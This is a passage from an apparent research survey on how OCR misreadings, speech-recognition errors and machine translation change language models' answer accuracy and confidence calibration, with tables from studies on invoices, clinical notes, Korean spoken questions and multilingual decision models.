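The two accuracies are on different scales, so comparing rows is more informative than comparing the two figures within a row. OCR did about equally well on watermarked pages and on pages with meaningful formatting, but GPT-5 answered 90% of the questions correctly for the watermarked pages and 53% for the formatted ones. A watermark spoils a few characters, which can usually be inferred from the surrounding words, whereas formatting such as red ink or a line through a word disappears completely and can't be recovered from the remaining text.

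In one example, a contract sets a delivery deadline of 60 days and a penalty of $2,000 per day, with the earlier terms of 90 days and $5,000 crossed out. The OCR text loses the strikethroughs and reads "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". Every character is correct, so the character error rate is zero, but the text doesn't show which terms apply. The model flagged a problem but attributed it to drafting errors in the contract. If the OCR had kept only the crossed-out figure, the clause would have looked normal.

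The score of 53% is low partly because people wrote this category's questions specifically about underlined, bold and red text, whereas GPT-5 generated the questions for the other types. Scores on ordinary questions about the same documents would probably have dropped less. The result shows how poor answers can be when OCR accuracy is high, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Whether a failure happens in search or in answering matters for confidence. With PaddleOCR-VL, the best OCR system on average, search and answer scores were both about 20 to 22 points lower than with perfect text on very long and very wide pages. On pages with meaningful formatting, search lost only 11 points, but answer accuracy fell by 41. GPT-5 usually had the right passage for these pages and still got the answer wrong. This is a likely setting for confident errors, since the passage is on topic and reads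 well. But "I can't tell which figure was in red" and a confident wrong figure both count as failures in an accuracy score, so we don't know how many of these errors were confident.

On historical books, which have vertical columns, traditional Chinese characters and woodblock print, GPT-5's accuracy depended heavily on the OCR system. It answered 8.63% of the questions correctly when GPT-4o had done the OCR and 83.45% when HunyuanOCR had. The documents and the answering model were the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from the OCR text. We could infer very little about either case from GPT-5's calibration on clean documents.

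### Why average OCR accuracy predicts answer errors poorly

Losses from scanning errors in MultiOCR-QA were smaller than they would be if misread words were scattered at random and every damaged answer were lost. In the English part, the word error rate is 25.9% and the average answer has two words, so random errors would damage about 45% of answers (1 − 0.741²). The actual losses were 8–15%. In the French part, with a word error rate of 19.0% and three-word answers, random errors would damage about 47% of answers, and the actual loss was about 20%. Errors tend to cluster in bad lines and bad pages, models can often restore a misspelled word, and important names may appear more than once.

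The prediction can also be far too low, because an error rate gives every character the same weight, whether it is in a page footer or a bank balance. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) gives examples from modern OCR software, including an extra digit that made a timeout ten times longer and a pressure value that was wrong by six orders of magnitude. Someone who asks about that timeout gets a wrong answer even though the rest of the page is almost perfect.

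Some errors involve no wrong characters. *FinCriticalED* (2025), a benchmark of financial documents, describes OCR output that puts a correct value under the wrong column heading, so that a profit for 2023 looks like the profit for 2024. This is also a fluent error, and the text gives a model asked about 2024 no sign that anything is wrong. *OCR Hinders RAG* found that edit distance, the usual measure of OCR quality, ranked systems poorly. GOT had a slightly better edit distance than Marker (0.27 compared with 0.28), but answers from its text scored 24.6, against 29.5 for Marker.

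It is best to measure both error rates and confidence on the passages and fields that people ask about. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends reporting calibration separately for critical fields and for each type of document, because a good average can hide a badly calibrated group. It adds that high confidence in the characters of a number doesn't mean the software has correctly recognized it as a debit or a credit.

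### Confidence on scanned documents

*Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation (DUDE)* (2023) was probably the first large benchmark to make confidence a standard part of document question answering. It has 41,541 questions on about 5,000 documents, both scanned and digital. Small models that read the documents' text had an ECE of 0.11 to 0.34, with the lower values coming from models trained on the dataset. All of these models are now obsolete, and there are no confidence results for the two larger models tested, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. There is also no corrected text for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the miscalibration came from OCR errors.

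DUDE shows that a model's confidence can become less reliable while its accuracy improves. When the T5 model could read 8,192 tokens of a document instead of 512, its answer score rose from 37.4 to 41.8. But its expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.11 to 0.17, and the area under its risk-coverage curve rose from 0.41 to 0.50, so its confidence was worse at picking out the answers to trust. We therefore can't infer from an accuracy loss on OCR text how the reliability of confidence changed.

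More recent work on business documents mostly uses models that read the page image directly. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, had Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite extract fields from invoices and advertising order forms. Stated confidence and agreement among five samples were both poor at separating right values from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.74. At most 7% of fields could be accepted using these signals if the error rate among them was to stay at or below 10%. Agreement was no better than stated confidence because the model often made the same mistake in all five samples.

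Choi, Paul and Singh (2026), in *CARLAR Influence*, found high confidence in a more specific mistake. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet read images of handwritten cheques, and sometimes returned the same amount for the figures and the words when the labels for the two differed. The ECE in these cases was as high as 0.93, which mostly reflects very high stated confidence, because the cases were errors by definition. The finding rules out using a match between the two readings as a safeguard.

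There is much less direct evidence on OCR text. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), a study of invoices, warns that a model copying OCR noise can give a wrong answer a high token probability, though the paper is mainly about combining several signals. *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata* (2026) measured agreement across whole systems instead of repeated samples. It paired each of two OCR models with two ways of extracting fields from the text, fixed rules and the language model Qwen3-8B. Accuracy was a little over 87% overall, but 98.7% on fields where all four combinations agreed.

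This result is better than the one Jin and colleagues got from repeated samples, probably because a second OCR model provides a new reading of the page. The two readings aren't fully independent, since 71% of the errors made with Qwen3-8B occurred with both OCR models. But when the outputs matched, they were nearly always right, so the errors apparently tended to differ even when they fell on the same fields. Catalogue entries for pottery are short and regular, so agreement may be less reliable on a faded newspaper.

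A confidence threshold that works on clean text may fail on damaged text. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* tested this with simulated typing errors on models that choose between fixed options. The errors lowered accuracy in Portuguese from 96.4% to 93.0%, and a threshold calibrated on clean text was no longer reliable. Training with noisy examples recovered about half of the lost accuracy without hurting performance on clean text. The study recommends calibrating on inputs that resemble the ones the system will receive. A company that handles both digital and scanned invoices would therefore test its threshold on scans, ideally ones processed with the same OCR software it uses.

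No published figures appear to compare a language model's confidence on raw and corrected text from historical newspapers. MultiOCR-QA has both versions of every passage, so making the comparison would require little more than rerunning the experiment and recording the model's confidence.

### Wrong passages and misread passages

Research on RAG has studied confidence in much more detail, but with irrelevant passages rather than misread ones. Suppose someone asks for the figure beside Hugoton in the 1919 Topeka newspaper. The search might return an irrelevant passage, such as the story about the consular agent in Mexico, or a misread one, such as the right table with the wrong digit. A model can tell from the text alone that the story doesn't answer the question, but not that the digit is wrong.

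*NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the first kind of noise on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. With ordinary search over Wikipedia, the ECE of the models' stated confidence averaged between 0.41 and 0.58. In a controlled experiment, two of the models received the correct passage either alone or with two others. Adding irrelevant passages, or related ones that didn't contain the answer, made the models more confident on average, but their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. Liu and colleagues suggest that models become more confident simply because they are given more text.

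Passages that supported a wrong answer were the most harmful, raising the ECE by about a third in both models, yet average confidence barely changed. They are the closest match to a fluent OCR error because they are clean text that states something false. But the models were also given the correct passage, so their input contained the contradiction. A misread invoice usually has no second copy to contradict it, so a model has even less reason to lower its confidence.

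Liu and colleagues then trained the models to judge each passage before answering, and to rely on what they already knew when the passages conflicted or none of them helped. This lowered the average ECE from 0.37–0.44 to 0.26–0.34, which is still poor. Relying on prior knowledge makes sense for trivia, where a model may well know the answer, but not for an invoice total, which it has to read from the document.

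OCR errors can also make a search return irrelevant passages. If the software misreads "Hugoton", for example, a search for the town may miss the table. *OCR Hinders RAG* shows that OCR text makes the right evidence harder to find. The results for irrelevant passages suggest that a small model might then become more confident. No experiment here follows a single question from the misread word through the failed search to the confidence of the final answer.

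## How do errors in speech transcripts affect answers and confidence?

Speech transcription can introduce errors into either the question or the passage the model uses to answer it. With scanned documents, errors usually affect only the passage, because someone types the question. A voice assistant may mishear a question and give a good answer to a different one. A model that searches recorded calls may receive the correct question but repeat a false statement created by an error in the transcript.

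### Misheard questions

Jung and Choi tested misheard questions in Korean in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (2026). They took 1,500 questions from a reading-comprehension dataset, converted them to speech with one synthetic voice, and added noise at seven levels. At the mildest level, +20 dB, the speech had 100 times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB the noise had ten times the power of the speech. OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 transcribed the questions, and four language models from 2023 and 2024 answered them using the original, error-free passages. The models' F1 scores fell as the character error rate (CER) rose:

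| | Correct text | Clean speech | +20 dB | +5 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CER of the question | 0% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 6.9% | 25.8% | 49.8% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.663 | 0.652 | 0.654 | 0.636 | 0.556 | 0.469 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.819 | 0.813 | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.666 | 0.518 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.849 | 0.841 | 0.839 | 0.824 | 0.710 | 0.580 |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 0.870 | 0.863 | 0.865 | 0.839 | 0.718 | 0.586 |

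On average, the models kept about 99% of their correct-text F1 at +20 dB, 96% at +5 dB and 67% at −10 dB. Stronger models didn't keep a larger share. At −10 dB, SOLAR, the weakest, kept 71%, and the others kept between 63% and 68%. This would make sense if transcription destroys information that even a good model can't restore. It is still surprising that the models kept so much of their F1 when half the characters were wrong. The passage probably helps, because a few intact words from the question may be enough to find the answer in it.

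Jung and Choi also looked at 1,206 transcripts that differed from the true question by one character. Qwen2.5 7B's F1 on these was 0.647, slightly below its average at −5 dB, where a quarter of characters were wrong. A Korean character represents a whole syllable, and many Korean word parts of Chinese origin are one syllable long, so one wrong character can produce a different word. In one example, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became a question about the calendar of the "first dynasty". The new question is well formed, so this is a fluent error. About 88% of the single-character errors were in content words, where F1 was 0.643, and the rest were in grammatical particles, where it was 0.677.

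The figure of 0.647 probably overstates the harm from one wrong character. The paper gives no score for the same questions with correct text, and questions about obscure names may be both easier to mishear and harder to answer. Across all 1,500 questions, transcripts of clean speech lowered Qwen2.5 7B's F1 by less than one point, even though about 3% of their characters were wrong.

The study measured accuracy but not confidence. Qwen2.5 7B's exact-match score fell by 2 points at +5 dB and by 27 points at −10 dB. If its confidence stayed the same, its overconfidence would have grown by those amounts. At −10 dB, however, the damage to the transcripts may often be visible, and the model's confidence may well have fallen.

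Real speech is likely to be harder. *HeySQuAD* (2023), a dataset of spoken questions, found that a recognizer made more errors on questions read by people than on synthetic ones. Jung and Choi also excluded all questions containing digits, which removed the errors that are hardest to notice. (They found that warning the models about recognition errors didn't reliably help, and that a model that heard the audio directly did better. Both results come up again later.)

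### Wrong question or wrong passage?

A model may be able to catch a misheard question if it also has a correct passage to compare it with. For example, if the question asks about a "first dynasty" but the passage describes the Qing calendar and never uses that phrase, the model could work out what the speaker meant, or at least be less confident. It can't make this comparison when the question comes without a passage, as when Billa's recognizer turned "mountie" into "Amante".

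Voice commands usually have no passage either. In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and a small Qwen2.5 model then chose the wrong object and action. The study scored the commands but didn't measure confidence.

The speaker knows what they asked, so they can also catch a misheard question. It therefore makes sense for a voice assistant to restate the question in its answer. For example, an answer that begins "The first dynasty used..." reveals a mistake that the name of a calendar alone would not.

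Neither check works when the error is in the passage. The question is correct, the transcript appears to answer it, and the person asking often wasn't there when the words were spoken. If a transcript contains the sentence "I take metformin", that is strong evidence that the patient takes metformin, so a model can reasonably be confident in that answer even when the sentence is a transcription error.

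### Clinical notes

The best-studied case of errors in the passage is medical software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) added background noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations, about 52 hours in total. Whisper-large-v3 transcribed each version, and the language model Qwen3-235B turned the transcripts into structured notes. GPT-5.2 then compared each note with a list of physician-checked facts and scored it from 1 to 5, with a score of 1 or 2 counted as unsafe.

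With mild, steady noise, such as that of an office or a cafeteria, the word error rate (WER) rose by only 0.71 points, from 16.54% to 17.25%, but the number of unsafe notes doubled from 37 (13.6%) to 74 (27.2%). The WER may have risen so little partly because noise introduced new errors while others happened to disappear. The paper emphasizes lost negations, but the share of consultations with a negation error rose only from 19.1% to 20.2% at this noise level, so most of the additional unsafe notes must have other causes.

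Far more of the notes were unsafe (66.9%) with background speech at the same relative volume, partly because words from other conversations can end up in the transcript.

The examples that Jiang and colleagues give are nearly all fluent errors:

- A patient who can climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before getting breathless can manage only "three or four steps" in the transcript.
- Pain that has lasted two hours has lasted two days.
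- "I don't see that larger circular rash" loses its "don't".

Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, had clinicians rate the consequences of transcription errors in two sets of doctor–patient dialogues, and found that word error rate (WER) correlated poorly with the clinicians' ratings. A transcript can also mislead when every word is correct. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes software that attributes a patient's complaint to the doctor, which turns a reported symptom into a clinical finding.

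None of these studies measured confidence, and clinical notes normally don't express any. A note that the patient has a rash reads the same whether the transcript was clear or barely usable. The system that Jiang and colleagues tested did have to support safety-critical statements with exact quotations from the transcript, which helps against fabrication by the language model but not against errors in the transcript.

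### Words that nobody said

Speech recognizers sometimes write fluent text unrelated to the audio. This is harder to deal with than a misheard word, because the invented text can be about anything. In another example from Jiang and colleagues, a patient describes a dull ache in one ankle, and the noisy transcript adds a question about blood in the stool and the words "I take Metformin".

This happens because silence or noise gives a recognizer almost no evidence for one text over another, so its built-in language model determines the output. Whisper, which generates text much as a language model does, is especially prone to this.

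How often fluent inventions occur depends on the recognizer. Sayed and colleagues found nine among flagged transcripts, eight from one NVIDIA recognizer and one from the other. Their automatic check also missed some. Among 700 unflagged transcripts from the first recognizer, two more were fluent inventions, which scales up to about 28 in the full set. That would bring the total to about 36, or 0.4% of that recognizer's 10,058 transcripts, though an estimate based on two cases is very rough. Gemini 2.5 Pro made all of these judgements.

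They also disabled the last layer of the component that processes the audio. The transcripts became garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 outputs they examined was a fluent invention. Disrupting the audio processing is therefore not enough to make a recognizer produce invented sentences. The recognizer presumably also needs a strong language model of its own, and without one, readers can usually see that the transcript is wrong.

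Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested Whisper on audio without speech, which should produce an empty transcript. Whisper-large-v3 produced text for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. In an earlier, larger test, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Whisper produced text in 40.3% of 301,317 runs. These rates apply to audio without speech, so their importance depends on how much silence and noise a recording contains.

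Zolkepli also searched collections of real recordings for words written where a speech detector found no speech, and for long runs of a repeated token. The rates per clip were:

| Recordings | Rate |
|---|---|
| YouTube clips with heavy background noise | 54.70% |
| Meetings recorded from a distance | 2.94% |
| Company earnings calls | 0.39% |
| Carefully prepared read speech | 0.01% |

These figures include repetition, which is a visible error, and exclude text invented while someone was speaking. The best estimate for speech itself is probably from a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, which Zolkepli cites. They used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of those were harmful, for example because they described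 violence. The rate was higher for people who paused for longer, so it may be lower for typical speakers.

Many inventions are stock phrases such as "thank you for watching". In the 2025 test, 1,270 repeated outputs accounted for 67% of inventions, so a list of known phrases can filter out many of them. The remaining third is more dangerous because it has no such pattern. *HALAS* (2026), a collection of inventions that people marked in transcripts of real speech, reports that a substantial number were severe.

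Training a recognizer to stay quiet can cause the opposite error. One Malay version of Whisper wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it left out the speech entirely in 58.0% of clips where someone repeated a word or phrase. For a language model's confidence, an omission is probably the safer of the two. If the patient's medication is missing from the transcript, the right response is that the transcript doesn't mention it, and a good model may say so. An invented medication turns the same question into one with a clear and wrong answer. (A dropped "not" is an exception, because it leaves a false statement behind.)

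### Could the language model notice?

A language model has little chance of noticing invented text in a transcript because it can't check the recording. Where a listener would hear silence or a fan, the model gets a sentence in the same style as the text around it.

A speech recognizer's internal states contain evidence of transcript quality that ordinary transcripts leave out. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) trained a simple classifier on these states, and it could tell good transcripts from severely degraded ones with up to 93.4% accuracy. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) tested language models on the transcripts alone and found that they missed many cases where Whisper had invented text. Telling the models what Whisper typically invents made their warnings substantially more precise, but the study still concluded that features of the text are not enough for reliable detection.

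Context sometimes shows that text in a transcript was invented. A question about blood in the stool is odd in a conversation about an ankle, and "thank you for watching" is odd in any consultation. But doctors do ask unrelated screening questions, and many patients take metformin, so a model that rejected every change of subject would also reject a lot of real speech.

### Deciding which answers to accept

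The closest thing to a test of confidence on real transcripts is *Auto Review* (Qamar, Raghuvanshi and colleagues, 2025), which studied a system that telephones American health insurers, asks about a patient's cover, and records details such as the name of the insurer's agent. Between 9.8% and 12.9% of the values in three important fields were wrong. Typical errors were a reference number beginning "Rina" instead of "Sabrina", or one with a missing zero.

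They then had language models check the recorded values against transcripts of the calls, approving some and sending the rest to a person. This is selective answering with a yes-or-no verdict instead of a probability. Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, did this in two ways. It either judged whether the recorded value was correct, or extracted the value from the transcript itself, with approval only if the two matched. The share of values approved (the coverage) can be estimated from the published precision and recall, if the error rates were the same in the test calls:

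| Field | Wrong before review | Judging: approved | Judging: wrong among approved | Extracting: approved | Extracting: wrong among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent name | 10.8% | 79% | 4.4% | 42% | 2.4% |
| Reference number | 12.9% | 69% | 5.0% | 26% | 2.1% |
| Group number | 9.8% | 61% | 2.0% | 32% | 0.6% |

Both methods approved mostly correct values, so a transcript with errors can still help decide which values to trust. Extracting the value again is a stricter test, because the model has to produce the same string without seeing the recorded one. It was safer but left most of the work to people. Neither method can catch an error that appears in both the recorded value and the transcript, and Qamar and colleagues report that transcript errors did lead to wrong approvals. These results are for one component, and the full production system includes further checks.

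Jiang and colleagues tried another form of abstention on their clinical notes. A second pass deleted unsupported statements and left important fields blank if no exact quotation supported them. This reduced the share of unsafe notes from 40.4% to 33.5% at the highest level of steady noise, and from 91.5% to 71.0% with equally loud background speech. The improvement is limited because invented and misheard sentences in the transcript can also be quoted exactly.

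### Asking the speaker

In a live conversation, the system can ask the speaker what they said. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, requires an agent to ask before any irreversible action that depends on an ambiguous name, code or number, but not before a simple lookup, where a mistake does little harm.

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, measured how much such questions help. They distorted spoken requests and had GPT-5.2 ask up to three rounds of questions about words that were probably wrong. Another copy of GPT-5.2 played the user, with a synthetic voice. On two sets of requests, the quality of the final responses, scored out of 100, was:

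| | OpenHermes | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted speech, no questions | 75.3 | 69.1 |
| Distorted speech, with questions | 82.7 | 82.5 |
| Clean speech | 86.0 | 83.9 |

The questions recovered most of the lost quality, and making the simulated user less cooperative didn't significantly change the result. However, the language model relied on detectors, trained on the speech recognizer's internal states, to locate likely errors and identify whether noise or an unfamiliar word had caused them. The result therefore supports giving the language model information from the recognizer, but it doesn't show that the model can detect a bad transcript on its own.

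Asking often enough without annoying people is also hard. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) used real recordings of meetings and dinner parties to simulate asking speakers to repeat only the few words that the recognizer had probably gotten wrong. The simulated replies came from recordings made by microphones close to the speakers. In the meetings, this removed 16% of the word errors but required roughly five interruptions per minute of speech. That rate might be acceptable when someone is dictating a prescription, but hardly in a meeting. The researchers measured errors in the transcript, not in answers based on it.

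Models that process audio directly may also fail to detect when they need clarification. Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, found that Qwen2-Audio usually predicted that its own transcription would be reliable, even for recordings it transcribed badly. Whisper's token probabilities are more informative, though *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that they become overconfident in severe noise.

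None of these studies measured a language model's probability for the same answer with both a correct and an incorrect transcript. The Korean questions would be convenient for a first test, because each one already exists as correct text and as transcripts at eight levels of quality, but they would cover only misheard questions. The simulated consultations would be more suitable for testing errors in the passage, using questions whose answers change when the transcript omits a "don't" or adds a medication that nobody mentioned.

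## How does machine-translated text affect answers and confidence?

Translated input and translated tests measure different things. Translated input stands in for a document written in another language, just as OCR output stands in for a page. For example, a company may translate a customer's Tamil letter into English before a language model reads it. A translated test measures how well a model handles the language the test was translated into, as when a researcher translates an English exam into Tamil.

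Translated tests and translated input may affect confidence differently. On a translated test, a model can get an answer wrong because the translation is faulty or because the model is weak in Tamil, and the unfamiliar language may lower its confidence. With translated input, the model is given English, usually its best language. If a sentence is mistranslated but the English reads well, the model has as little to indicate the error as it does when an invoice total is misread.

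Tests translated from English are easier to make because the English answer key still applies. But testing translated input properly requires documents that people wrote in other languages, with answers checked against the originals.

### Confidence falls half as far as accuracy

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, ran a translated test in November 2026 on 25 decision models. These are language models fine-tuned to give a probability to each option in a fixed list, such as the possible meanings of a customer's request. Software then acts on the probability directly. The 25 models came from the top of a public leaderboard, and nearly all were built on Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 or Qwen3.5. They answered 1,880 English questions and 23,746 matching versions in 13 other languages. The changes from English, in percentage points, included:

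| Language | Accuracy | Confidence | Growth in overconfidence | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | +2.7 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | +3.5 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | +2.7 | 91.8% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | +2.3 | 92.4% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.8 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | +0.3 | 93.8% |
| Mean of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | +1.6 | 92.6% |

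In English, the models were close to calibrated on average, with confidence exceeding accuracy by 0.4 points, so most of the overconfidence in other languages was not present there. Overconfidence grew much more than average on some tasks, and it rose by 11.6 points on Swahili safety questions, such as whether a request is harmful.

The last column shows the effect on selective answering. For each model, Du and colleagues found the lowest confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy among the accepted English answers, then applied it to the other languages. In Tamil, the accepted answers were 90.0% accurate, which is double the English error rate. Coverage fell only from 85% to 80%, so a company watching the number of cases sent for review would see little sign of the extra errors.

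A separate threshold for Tamil can restore 95% accuracy, but it accepts only 60% of the answers. The share is this low because the models also became worse at ranking their Tamil answers, with the AUROC falling from 0.895 to 0.853. Setting the threshold also requires labelled data. Accuracy among accepted answers averaged 93.7% with 50 labelled questions per language and reached 94.9% with 500.

The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points in Tamil, while the other 17 lost only 2.9 to 5.7 on the same text. A translation that had lost the answer would hurt all 25 models, so the smallest loss, 2.9 points, is a rough upper limit on the damage from such translations. The rest mostly reflects how well each model reads Tamil. Du and colleagues found that Qwen3.8 was also weak in Tamil before any fine-tuning. These figures are therefore much more informative about using models in Tamil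 than about errors in translated text.

### The source of the translation

About two-thirds of the non-English questions were human translations or originals. The creators of the datasets had produced others by machine translation, and Du and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model from OpenAI, translate the rest. The results differed sharply by source:

| Source | Share of questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Growth in overconfidence |
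|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 64% | −4.1 | −2.2 | +1.9 |
| Dataset authors' machine translation | 15% | −5.3 | −2.4 | +3.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21% | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |

The three groups contain different tasks and languages, so GPT-6 Astra's large lead over human translators doesn't show that it translates better. Du and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to translate whatever the existing datasets lacked. Accuracy fell by only 0.5 points on a test of when a model should call a tool, which GPT-6 Astra translated in full. It fell by 9.8 points on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, which was 77% human translation. XNLI may simply be harder to translate, whether a person or a model does it.

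In a test of recognizing toxic text, people translated the Swahili version and GPT-6 Astra translated the Tamil one. Accuracy fell by 37 points on the Swahili version, but we can't tell from comparing the two versions whether a difference in accuracy comes from the language or the translator.

Du and colleagues therefore ran a paired control. All 25 models answered the same questions in English, in the existing human translation and in a new translation by GPT-6 Astra. They used 100 questions per language from XNLI and from Belebele, a reading-comprehension test with a short passage for each question. With the questions, languages and models held constant, only the translation differed:

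| Test and language | Accuracy, human | Accuracy, GPT-6 Astra | Overconfidence, human | Overconfidence, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, mean of 13 | 94.1% | 97.7% | +0.3 | −1.3 |
| Belebele, Tamil | 83.5% | 92.6% | +3.9 | +0.6 |
| Belebele, German | 98.8% | 99.0% | −2.7 | −1.8 |
| XNLI, mean of 10 | 81.2% | 87.1% | +3.6 | +1.4 |
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 76.8% | 86.2% | +8.2 | +2.4 |
| XNLI, Spanish | 86.4% | 86.8% | +0.9 | +2.4 |

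Accuracy was higher on GPT-6 Astra's translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, though only 12 of the differences were statistically significant. Overconfidence was lower in 18 of the 23. The five exceptions were Chinese, Arabic and German on Belebele, and Spanish and German on XNLI. In most of these five, the two translations also gave fairly similar accuracy.

The control shows that the choice of translation alone can change both accuracy and overconfidence, sometimes by more than the choice of language. A test that uses English questions translated by a language model can therefore make the tested model look safer in Vietnamese than it would be on text from a person.

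### Why this doesn't make translation harmless

Du and colleagues suggest that a language model's translations stay close to the English and are therefore easier for other models to read. Their instructions may have helped, because GPT-6 Astra received all parts of a question together and had to keep names and terms consistent across them. A word in the question was therefore likely to match the same word in the passage. In contrast, the English version of the Tagsatzung sentence in MultiOCR-QA uses two different names for one institution.

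GPT-6 Astra may also have been more accurate than some of the human translators. No native speaker reviewed its translations, but the answer key came from the English, so accuracy of 97.7% on Belebele means they nearly always kept the information needed for the answers. Some loss remained, with accuracy 4 points below English on XNLI and 6 points below on Tamil Belebele.

A customer's letter lacks most of these advantages. The Belebele passages were clear, edited English prose, and each question had four possible answers, which limited the errors a reader could make. A letter may contain misspellings, dialect, local names and ambiguous sentences, and it has no English original for the translation to stay close to.

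In the paired control, the easier-to-read version usually improved accuracy more than confidence, so overconfidence fell. But a fluent translation of a Tamil letter is just as easy to read where it is wrong, and in those passages its fluency can raise confidence without raising accuracy.

Suppose someone tells a voice assistant in Swahili to wake them at "saa mbili asubuhi". This literally means "hour two of the morning", but Swahili speakers traditionally count the hours from dawn, so it refers to eight o'clock. If a machine translator writes "two in the morning", the English is clear, and a model asked when the alarm is set for would probably be very confident in the wrong answer. A test translated from English would rarely include this error, because its times were originally written in English.

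### Calibration in Marathi and other languages

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found that translation can leave calibration almost unchanged. This was another translated test. Google Translate turned 1,650 English trivia, mathematics and logic questions into Marathi, an Indian language, and two native speakers checked samples. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each question, then stated how likely their answer was to be right. Their ECE changed as follows from English to Marathi:

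| | Trivia | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ECE in English | 0.194 | 0.315 | 0.286 |
| GPT-5.4, change in Marathi | −0.005 | −0.016 | +0.019 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ECE in English | 0.077 | 0.108 | 0.472 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, change in Marathi | +0.045 | +0.016 | +0.040 |

GPT-5.4 was about as badly calibrated in Marathi as in English, and Claude's calibration was slightly worse in Marathi. This could still be consistent with the results from the 25 decision models. The margins of error on the English values are between 0.02 and 0.06, so the test could easily have missed the 2 or 3 point increase in overconfidence that Du and colleagues found in their harder languages.

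Kale also had native speakers write 201 questions about local events, using Marathi news reports. On these questions, the ECE was 0.287 for GPT-5.4 and 0.255 for Claude, well above their values for English trivia. As Kale points out, the local questions differ from the translated ones in several ways, so the gap can't be attributed to local knowledge alone. A model that answers from a document would depend less on local knowledge, but without it the model would still find a mistranslated place name harder to notice.

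Models can also become underconfident outside English. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight older model families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on an exam that people had translated into 14 languages. LLaMA3's average ECE rose from 0.046 in English to 0.231 in the other languages, where it was underconfident. Aya, a model trained for many languages, was overconfident in every language, including English. Qwen3's ECE changed little, from 0.121 to 0.137. Outside English, all eight were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which a shift in average confidence can't explain.

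Accuracy accounts for some of these differences. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that models were significantly better calibrated in English than in every other language tested except French, and that calibration error was lower where accuracy was higher.

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) examined this problem more closely in 16 African languages, using exam questions translated by people and seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The AUROC of the models' token probabilities was 0.82 in English but 0.60 in the African languages. Confidence ranks answers poorly on hard questions even in English, so Grimbly repeated the comparison using only the hardest English questions, selected so that accuracy in English matched accuracy in the African languages. The gap almost disappeared. Most of it remained when he instead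 compared questions whose English versions were equally difficult, but the models still answered the African versions less accurately. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the models' confidence is inherently less reliable in these languages or the questions are just harder for them.

The practical effect is large in either case. To keep the error rate on accepted answers in African languages no higher than its overall error rate in English, a model could accept only 7.6% of those answers. Rescaling confidence separately for each language cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.43 to about 0.05 but didn't raise that share, because the answers stayed in the same order when ranked by confidence.

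### Translating into English before answering

Models usually do best in English, so translating everything into English first is a natural approach. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three commercial decision models: OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider. The models had to decide what a person wanted from a voice assistant, and the software accepted an answer if its probability was at least 0.9.

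The first test used 1,000 translated requests in 51 languages, such as "hey siri what's the time". For that request, gpt-6-luna chose the right option in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively, so the software accepted only the English answer. Among requests that a model got right in both English and another language, the software accepted the English version 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average.

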